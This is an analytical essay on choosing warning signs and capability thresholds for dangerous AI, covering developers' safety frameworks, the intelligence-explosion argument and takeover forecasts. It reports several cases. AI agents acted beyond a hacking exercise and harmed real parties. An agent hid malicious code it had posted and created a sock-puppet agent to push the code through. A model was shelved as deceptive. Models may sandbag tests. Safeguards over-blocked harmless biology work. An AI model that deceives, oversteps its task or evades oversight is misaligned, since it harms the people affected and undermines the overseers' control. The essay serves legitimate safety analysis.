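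The rebuttal, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compares Etzioni's advice to withholding money from disease control until a local outbreak looks likely to become a pandemic. A defender of Etzioni could reply that public health agencies have past pandemics to study, while nobody knew in 2020 what a human-level AI would look like, so early work might solve the wrong problem. But one reader of the rebuttal pointed out that some work can't wait. If several lines of research could lead to AGI and only some of them would produce a system that people can use safely, we need to find out which ones before companies commit to one.

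Brooks has a better reply, that dangerous machines won't arrive suddenly. In 2017 he argued that less capable and less belligerent machines would come before any superintelligences that wanted to get rid of us, that merely annoying machines would come before those, and that we would adapt along the way. This would make *W* longer, but only if progress is slow as well as gradual, and only if people treat the annoying machines as a warning rather than getting used to them.

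Etzioni also objected to preparing for a very unlikely disaster just because it would be so bad. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong might be infinite. In the earlier condition for taking a precaution, *p* > *C*/*L*, Pascal makes the loss *L* infinite, so any probability above zero justifies any cost. That is a good reason to distrust infinite losses. But the rebuttal assumes an ordinary probability, higher than the chance of having a car accident today, which is enough for people to wear seat belts. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell co-wrote in reply to an earlier article by Etzioni, added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known case for early work never depended on superhuman AI being imminent.

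Even if a sign did leave enough time, driving might be the wrong sign, because a task can be hard for machines for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are. Brooks observed in January that a four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and a nine-year-old can carry a light package up strange steps to a dark porch, while no robot had shown that it could do the whole delivery. He also said that robots can't safely help frail people out of bed, partly because of problems in materials and design that machine learning won't solve. Poor dexterity could keep robots from doing such work for decades without slowing down an AI that improves other AI on a computer.

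Physical competence matters because an AI without it would need people to run its power stations and replace its chips. But an AI with a bank account could presumably pay them. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

A system could also be dangerous long before it could drive in snow, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Etzioni did not deny that narrower systems could do harm, and in 2020 he was already alarmed by AI forgeries, which he said had put "the fabric of reality" under siege. His advice to wait applies to fears of a machine takeover, but a machine that still drove badly might be able to do much of what a takeover requires, such as breaking into computers and deceiving people.

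Requiring mastery in all conditions delays the benchmark further. Suppose a car masters sunny suburbs in year 1, crowded city centers in year 5 and icy mountain roads in year 25. It meets the benchmark only in year 25, when it masters the hardest condition. If the abilities it needed in the city were the ones that matter for danger, the warning comes 20 years late. People who remember the Logic Theorist like this benchmark because it produces few false alarms, but it makes a missed alarm more likely.

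The benchmark could require most conditions instead of all, since many human drivers have never coped with an icy mountain road, but someone would then have to decide how many conditions are enough and how much help the machine may have. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks maintained in July 2026 that Waymo's taxis were not driverless in the sense that companies had promised, because people could intervene remotely, yet he agreed to count them towards one of his forecasts. Both decisions were reasonable, and they show that even a benchmark that looks clear in advance can require judgment when a machine gets close to it.

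### Choosing warning signs from a map

Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, argued that naming a warning sign in advance is valuable because it commits people to rethinking their opinion if the sign appears. But when he asked survey participants which sign should trigger drastic intervention, answers ranged from an AI that refuses commands to one that hallucinates, as chatbots already did. One participant wanted to see a list of signs but expected no agreement on it.

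Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts from several fields what current systems can't do. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. This makes better use of their knowledge than asking them to forecast human-level AI.
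2. Have the experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. The experts discuss their differences and vote if they can't agree.
3. Choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock many others, and the bottlenecks, which block the way to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They started from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows themselves to illustrate the method. The table shows part of their map, and the last column counts the milestones reachable by following the arrows in this part.

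| Milestone | What it would directly help with | Milestones downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the parts of a situation and tracking their roles ("variable binding") | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming abstract concepts, flexible memory | 9 |
| Flexible memory | Learning from changing data, learning continually, revising old interpretations | 3 |
| Forming abstract concepts | Positing things that can't be observed | 2 |
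| Positing things that can't be observed, such as intentions | Reasoning about causes | 1 |

Variable binding lets a system distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It is the clearest canary in this part of the map because all nine other milestones come after it. Cremer and Whittlestone also chose flexible memory and positing unobservables as canaries. Positing unobservables has only one milestone after it, but it is the only route shown to causal reasoning.

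The map helps explain why driving is a poor warning sign. Driving draws on many abilities, but few others depend on it, so it would sit near the end of such a map, with few arrows leading out. Machines might master it only shortly before human-level AI arrives, or even afterwards if the definition of human-level AI doesn't require it. Etzioni's first canary, a machine that can set up its own learning problems, would be a much better warning sign because the machine could use that ability to acquire many others. The philosopher John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni at Stanford, thought it the best of the four.

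It can be difficult to tell when a machine has reached an early milestone. We can watch a car drive through a snowstorm, but researchers can argue for years about whether a language model really binds variables or merely behaves as if it does. Language models learned to write grammatically and do advanced mathematics without any agreed moment at which they reached that milestone. The assumed links between milestones may also be wrong, since engineers sometimes reach a milestone by a route nobody predicted.

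Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that their map was uncertain and that the only way to test the method is to use it and track its predictions. They preferred monitoring too many canaries to monitoring too few, because they considered a missed warning worse than wasted effort. They also noted that a good map of the obstacles to powerful AI could help people build it faster. The method also assumes some delay between milestones. If reaching a canary led to very rapid progress on everything downstream, even an accurate map would give little useful warning.

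The method can also be applied to developments other than human-level AI. In another example, Cremer and Whittlestone considered what would make it cheaper to manipulate voters online. Interviews with people who run such campaigns might show that targets stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Conversational ability would then be the bottleneck, and progress in a skill such as detecting people's sentiments might be an early warning. That warning wouldn't require a machine to master a whole domain. But the method doesn't identify which events to fear, so its users have to choose those first.

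## The view that specific dangerous abilities matter, not human-level performance

Most large AI developers start with the disasters they fear and work backwards to the abilities that would make those disasters more likely. They don't wait for human-level performance, because a disaster may need only one or two abilities, and a machine could have those while being very bad at most other work.

An AI system with a single dangerous ability could enable a disaster, because people can supply whatever else is needed. Someone who wants to make a weapon may already have the motive, money and laboratory, and lack only the knowledge. A system that provides that knowledge makes the attack possible, even if it does everything else badly. AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so nobody can count on the dangerous abilities arriving last.

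*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation organization METR, lists twelve developers that have published policies based on this reasoning, including Meta, Amazon and South Korea's Naver.

### How developers build a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models of Google DeepMind, describes the process in some detail:

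1. Write a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm with an AI model and how. Google looks for the main paths that it can foresee.
2. Work out which abilities the model would need. Google sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities that would be enough, and calls it a critical capability level.
3. Test for those abilities. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because an attacker might work harder than the company to get the most out of it.
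4. Leave a safety margin. Google sets an "alert threshold" that should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
5. Promise safeguards. When a model reaches the critical level, Google strengthens its protection against theft. It releases the model only after an internal body has accepted a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

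The margin should depend on how fast the ability is growing. If a model's score on a test rises by *g* points a month and the company tests every *T* months, the alarm must be set at least *g* × *T* points below the dangerous level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that pace, a company that tested every three months would need a margin of 49 points, or about half the scale. OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach its cyber threshold.

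### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google word their thresholds differently, even for the same danger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The table paraphrases the High level.

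| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher: can substitute for the scarce expertise that novel weapons require | Can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
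| Cyberattack | No threshold in the policy's table | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Lower: its use has substantially accelerated AI progress. Higher: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

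Anthropic's doubling is more demanding than it may sound. If bigger computers and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind AI models by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) at double speed. Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Google gives no figure for "substantially", so its lower threshold leaves more room for judgment. AI would probably reach OpenAI's High level much earlier than either of these thresholds, since a good assistant for each researcher is far less capable than a replacement.

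The definitions for AI research do use human performance as a benchmark, since Anthropic and Google both ask whether machines could replace their own staff. But those staff are a small group of people who do one kind of work, and a system could replace all of them without being able to do the job of a nurse or a plumber.

Google recommends its strictest security for models that could automate AI research, because a thief with enough computers could use a stolen model to develop other dangerous abilities quickly. It recommends less strict security for models that are good at cyberattacks, partly because defenders can automate too.

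### Biology

Anthropic calls its lower biological and chemical threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. The threat model for CB-1 is a person or group with something like an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known weapon. The threat model for CB-2 is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The team wants to make a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, but it lacks any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design one.

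For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to screen conversations for dangerous content using programs called classifiers, exempt trusted users, reward people who find ways around the safeguards, and protect the models against theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise governments on detecting such threats early.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treated as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and safeguards, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to other models.

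Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Its system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which people had 16 hours to use the model on two research problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

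Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Its reasoning makes sense if specialist judgment is scarce, since producing an unworkable plan in two days instead of three weeks doesn't replace a specialist. It would be less convincing if a capable team could use the time saved to test and discard many bad plans. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

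*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices, the concern behind CB-1. In this randomized trial, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resembled steps in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

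The trial is good evidence that chatbots in 2025 could not turn beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so even if the AI had doubled the number who succeeded to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. We also can't infer from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

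If the models help weapons makers less than Anthropic assumes, its safeguards hinder biologists unnecessarily. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because it had been blocking too much harmless work. The model continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which can help both medicine and weapons makers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which repeatedly gives models the same set of biology questions, found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless ones until early November, when the figure rose to 57%.

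One way to reduce this drawback is to vary the safeguards by user. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Mowshowitz worries more about how Anthropic judges gradual improvement than about the missing score. Each new model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement isn't enough to matter. He argues that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic mistakes, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar problem among the limitations of its analysis of misalignment,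 meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report says that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

The tests can make this worse, because an exercise with expert teams takes time to organize and a company can't easily repeat it for every version of a model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticized Anthropic's dependence on such labor-intensive evaluations and noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

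Developers can reply that safety margins exist for this reason. Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the margin too small. Margins can only allow for jumps of a size that somebody expected, but they don't have to be precise to be useful. A company can act as soon as it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, without waiting for proof.

OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyberattack. After new test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The warning system worked in that the company noticed. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when OpenAI published the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified the safeguards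 a Critical model would need. A warning is less useful if the company still has to specify those safeguards after receiving it.

### Companies as their own judges

The companies write these thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to spend money on safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to prefer finding that the model has not crossed it.

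A developer can also move the threshold. CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" to make novel weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that could substitute for world-leading specialists, and described the change in a system card as a clarification. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that a shortage of brilliant specialists may not be the only thing preventing such weapons. In its summary of later tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, though less clearly than previous models. It conceded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The change had less practical effect because Anthropic expanded the biological safeguards on the public version anyway.

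Anthropic has also weakened some of its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 version of the policy turned several things Anthropic had promised to do by itself into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. Google's framework similarly lets Google count a release as less risky if a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. These arguments are reasonable for a single company, but if every company used them, no threshold would make any company stop.

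Outside review is the obvious remedy. Anthropic's policy requires a review by people with no financial interest in the company when a model crosses the AI-research threshold and the company has removed important information from its public risk report. METR has already shown that such a review can contradict the company. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the AI-research threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, a securities filing, that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. But METR's review had come out only five days earlier, almost four months after the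 date Anthropic's August judgment applied to, and METR had no power to make the company act.

When a company publishes its own thresholds, outsiders can at least tell if it later changes them, which they can't do with informal assurances. Anthropic publishes its policy and keeps a record of changes, so Mowshowitz could compare the old wording of CB-2 with the new.

### Dangers nobody listed

A list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and even well-informed companies disagree about what belongs on it. Google has an "exploratory" threshold for manipulating people's beliefs and behavior, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and handles it through usage rules for its products. OpenAI was still researching how to measure several other dangers, including models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold,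 but the company still tests for cyber abilities and adds safeguards, and it held back Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability. This suggests that a cautious company can act on dangers missing from its list, but outsiders can hold the company only to what is on the list.

Developers can add to their lists as they learn more. In April Google introduced a second, lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. The AI-research threshold provides some protection against unlisted dangers. Anthropic includes it because AI that speeds up AI development could bring about all the other threats, "and more", very quickly. The threshold would still miss a new danger from a model that didn't help AI researchers. Tracking general ability has an advantage here, because a very broad and capable system is a reason for concern even if nobody can say what it would do.

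### Ability and behavior

Tests of what a system can do don't show what it will do. This limitation matters less for misuse, because the person who wants to make a weapon supplies the intention. A system that causes a disaster on its own must have the ability and also use it. A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe either because it can't cause a catastrophe or because it won't.

A hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that a score for completing a task can miss dangerous behavior. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet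 access, and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that its public models have, so the 21% rate doesn't predict what ordinary users would see. The test does show that a model can cause harm that nobody asked for while working on a legitimate task.

Good behavior is harder to establish than ability. One successful break-in shows that a model can break into computers, but a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave differently when the consequences are real. One limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, a problem OpenAI is studying. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried to do well.

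Anthropic's policy lets the company change its argument for safety as models improve. As long as a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is only barely plausible, the company can rely heavily on the model's limited abilities. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need other evidence too, such as close monitoring and signs that models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

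In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" as of July 2026. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

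The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If they are right, their findings are reassuring only about models of about the same ability. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and each improvement weakens the argument that a model can't do serious harm, unless the evidence that it won't gets better at the same rate.

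OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back because of how the model behaved. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorized. The thresholds in the table all concern ability, so none of them would have stopped the release for those reasons. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned.

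## The view that worry should come before any benchmark is passed

The people most worried about advanced AI accept testing for dangerous abilities, but they object to waiting for a test result before preparing. They think AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, and that people will still be arguing about the signs when it does.

### From human level to far beyond it

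Good (1962) described an early version of the intelligence explosion three years before his famous paper. He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine that matched a baby would cost many times more, but one that matched "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach the machine about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, which would set off "an explosive development in science".

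Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the worry since then has been about whether that condition can be met.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises:

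1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This is the weakest premise.
4. There will therefore be AI++.

Each step fails if something stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers was also cautious about timing, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two.

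Chalmers supported the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should eventually manage it too. The second premise relies on the fact that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works. There are exceptions, such as biological reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but, as Chalmers observed, doesn't produce geniuses when people get better at it.

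The third premise is the weakest because it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in an example Chalmers gave, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both calculations assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and he accepted that people could dispute this.

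Chalmers thought large gains were more likely than shrinking ones. He argued that Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could not. The example is suggestive, but one inventor is little evidence about a long series of machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky studied what a mind gains by reinvesting its abilities in improving itself, but he still called the subject an open problem.

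The most important part of Chalmers's paper for choosing a benchmark may be a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. An explosion could start from any ability that lets a system build successors with proportionately more of the same ability. Programming is one candidate. Other abilities would grow too if they were correlated with programming ability, or if better programmers could build systems that had them. In principle the process could begin with a machine well below human level overall, although Chalmers wasn't sure that any such machine could sustain it. If one could, people who waited for a machine that matched humans at everything would miss the start of the explosion.

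He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they expected the US government would not try to prevent such machines, for fear that another country would build them first.

The argument doesn't specify when human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He still wanted people in 2010 to think about the consequences, because even a small chance of a singularity would matter so much.

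### Smoke without an alarm

Even a rapid intelligence explosion might leave time to prepare if everybody saw it coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they won't see it coming.

The essay begins with experiments that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to answer a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When students sat in threes, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People don't want to panic about something that isn't an emergency, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, and sees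 only calm faces.

A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave the building without looking foolish. Smoke coming under a door is a much stronger sign of fire than an alarm, and Yudkowsky couldn't recall an alarm that had gone off because of an actual fire. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, all open to dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

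One reason to worry early is that even the people closest to a technology can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He granted that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argued that the two situations feel the same to the people in them.

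A reader of the essay explained why this needn't be a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that lands on 1. If breakthroughs arrive like that, a sensible forecaster will still predict a distant date the day before one happens.

Outsiders are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else finds out later. This applies to AI when companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. For instance, the mathematics papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from a model that nobody outside the company could use.

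Yudkowsky also doubted that confident skeptics had a theory of what machines would be unable to do. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident no machine would achieve in the next two years. After a silence, they said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and that no machine would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles like Etzioni's one about the trophy that won't fit in a bag because "it" is too large. At the time, machines scored between 50 and 60%, and a paper soon afterwards reported up to 70%. The prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, but he cared more about the silence, because it showed how little researchers who were sure about the coming decades could say about the next two years.

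Achievements are also hard to interpret because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory, for example, mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo more worrying because its methods were more general, though he didn't claim to know how many years of warning it gave.

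He concluded that no sign short of a working AGI would convince everyone that it was time to act. He predicted that when the signs became blatant, a few sober people might suggest that AGI was 15 years away, while the heads of major research groups kept publishing articles against alarmism.

Nine years later, that prediction looks about half right. Prominent researchers can now say without embarrassment that superhuman AI may be close, and some say so in far stronger terms than Yudkowsky expected. But researchers still disagree about what the evidence means, and his argument depends only on that disagreement.

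His analogy suggests a remedy he didn't pursue. As another reader pointed out, people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. Governments and companies could choose a signal to serve as the alarm for AI, even an arbitrary one, and rehearse their response. The developers' dangerous-capability thresholds are a step in that direction. They don't serve the social function of an alarm, though, since Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its AI-research threshold didn't commit anyone else to anything.

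### When it pays to prepare early

Even if Yudkowsky is right that the warning may come too late, we still have to work out how much to spend on preparing before it comes. The earlier rule for precautions applies, with *p* replaced by *q*, the chance that the danger is real and the warning arrives too late. Preparing now is justified if *q* × *L* (the loss averted) exceeds *C* (the cost).

If preparation takes five years and the warning comes two years before the danger, anyone who waits for the warning will be three years short. People can leave the last two years of work until after the warning, but they must finish the first three years' work before it comes. Since they don't know when that will be, they have to start now.

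We don't know how much notice a warning would give. It might be two years or ten. Suppose early preparation takes 1 unit of resources and could avert a loss of 100 units. It is then worthwhile if *q*, the probability that it averts the loss, is above 1%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Chance that a real danger gives less than five years' warning | *q* | Expected saving (*q* × 100) | Better choice at a cost of 1 |
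|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10 | Prepare now |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5 | Prepare now |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 | No difference |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | Wait |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5 | Wait |

For someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a late warning is below one in ten. So a person can take the danger seriously and still wait, but only if they are very confident that the warning will come in time. Yudkowsky argues against that confidence in his essay.

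The calculation leaves out two things that shift the threshold for *q* in opposite directions. Late preparation still has some value. If two of the five years of work would avert two-fifths of the loss, starting early saves only the other 60 units, and *q* has to exceed about 1.7%. But people who wait and do get a warning will have to prepare then, so the extra cost of starting now is less than 1.

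The cost of preparing also depends on what it involves. Paying some researchers to study how to control advanced AI costs much less than halting its development. If a halt cost 20 units and averted the same loss, *q* would have to be above 20% to justify it. A person could therefore consistently support the research and oppose the halt.

### Christiano's warning

Some people who want to prepare early think we may have a lot of time. One guest Wiblin interviewed gave 2038 as a median date for AI capable of taking over the world, but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. The guest wanted governments to hedge against an early arrival and to begin work on treaties and institutions that might take many years.

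MIRI is more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, a statement of its position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) said they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They expected human extinction if researchers built it with anything like their current understanding. They also noted that Go programs took only a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If other abilities improve as quickly, a benchmark set at human level will give very little warning.

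The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, which was that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip".

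The following week, in Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there was no slowdown. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Christiano expects a loss of control because training rewards a system for getting a high score, not for wanting to help people. As a system becomes more capable, it gets better at achieving the score in ways its trainers didn't intend. His example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and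 created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, compared supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

The incident is good evidence that an AI can deceive people in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it, but weaker evidence for a takeover, which would require machines to keep winning after people started to fight back.

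The timing rests on different evidence. In extracts published in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said that his main short-term worry was the growing automation of AI research, the process that Good described. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he changed his view because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in a month and METR measured faster progress at Anthropic.

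So Christiano thinks there will be signs before the danger arrives. He told the Toronto audience that the field had already seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad were to happen." He also admitted that few people share his view that AI companies should stop improving their training methods for now. This resembles the situation Yudkowsky described, in which one person points at the smoke and many others in the room are unconvinced.

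### Is this a forecast or a permanent alarm?

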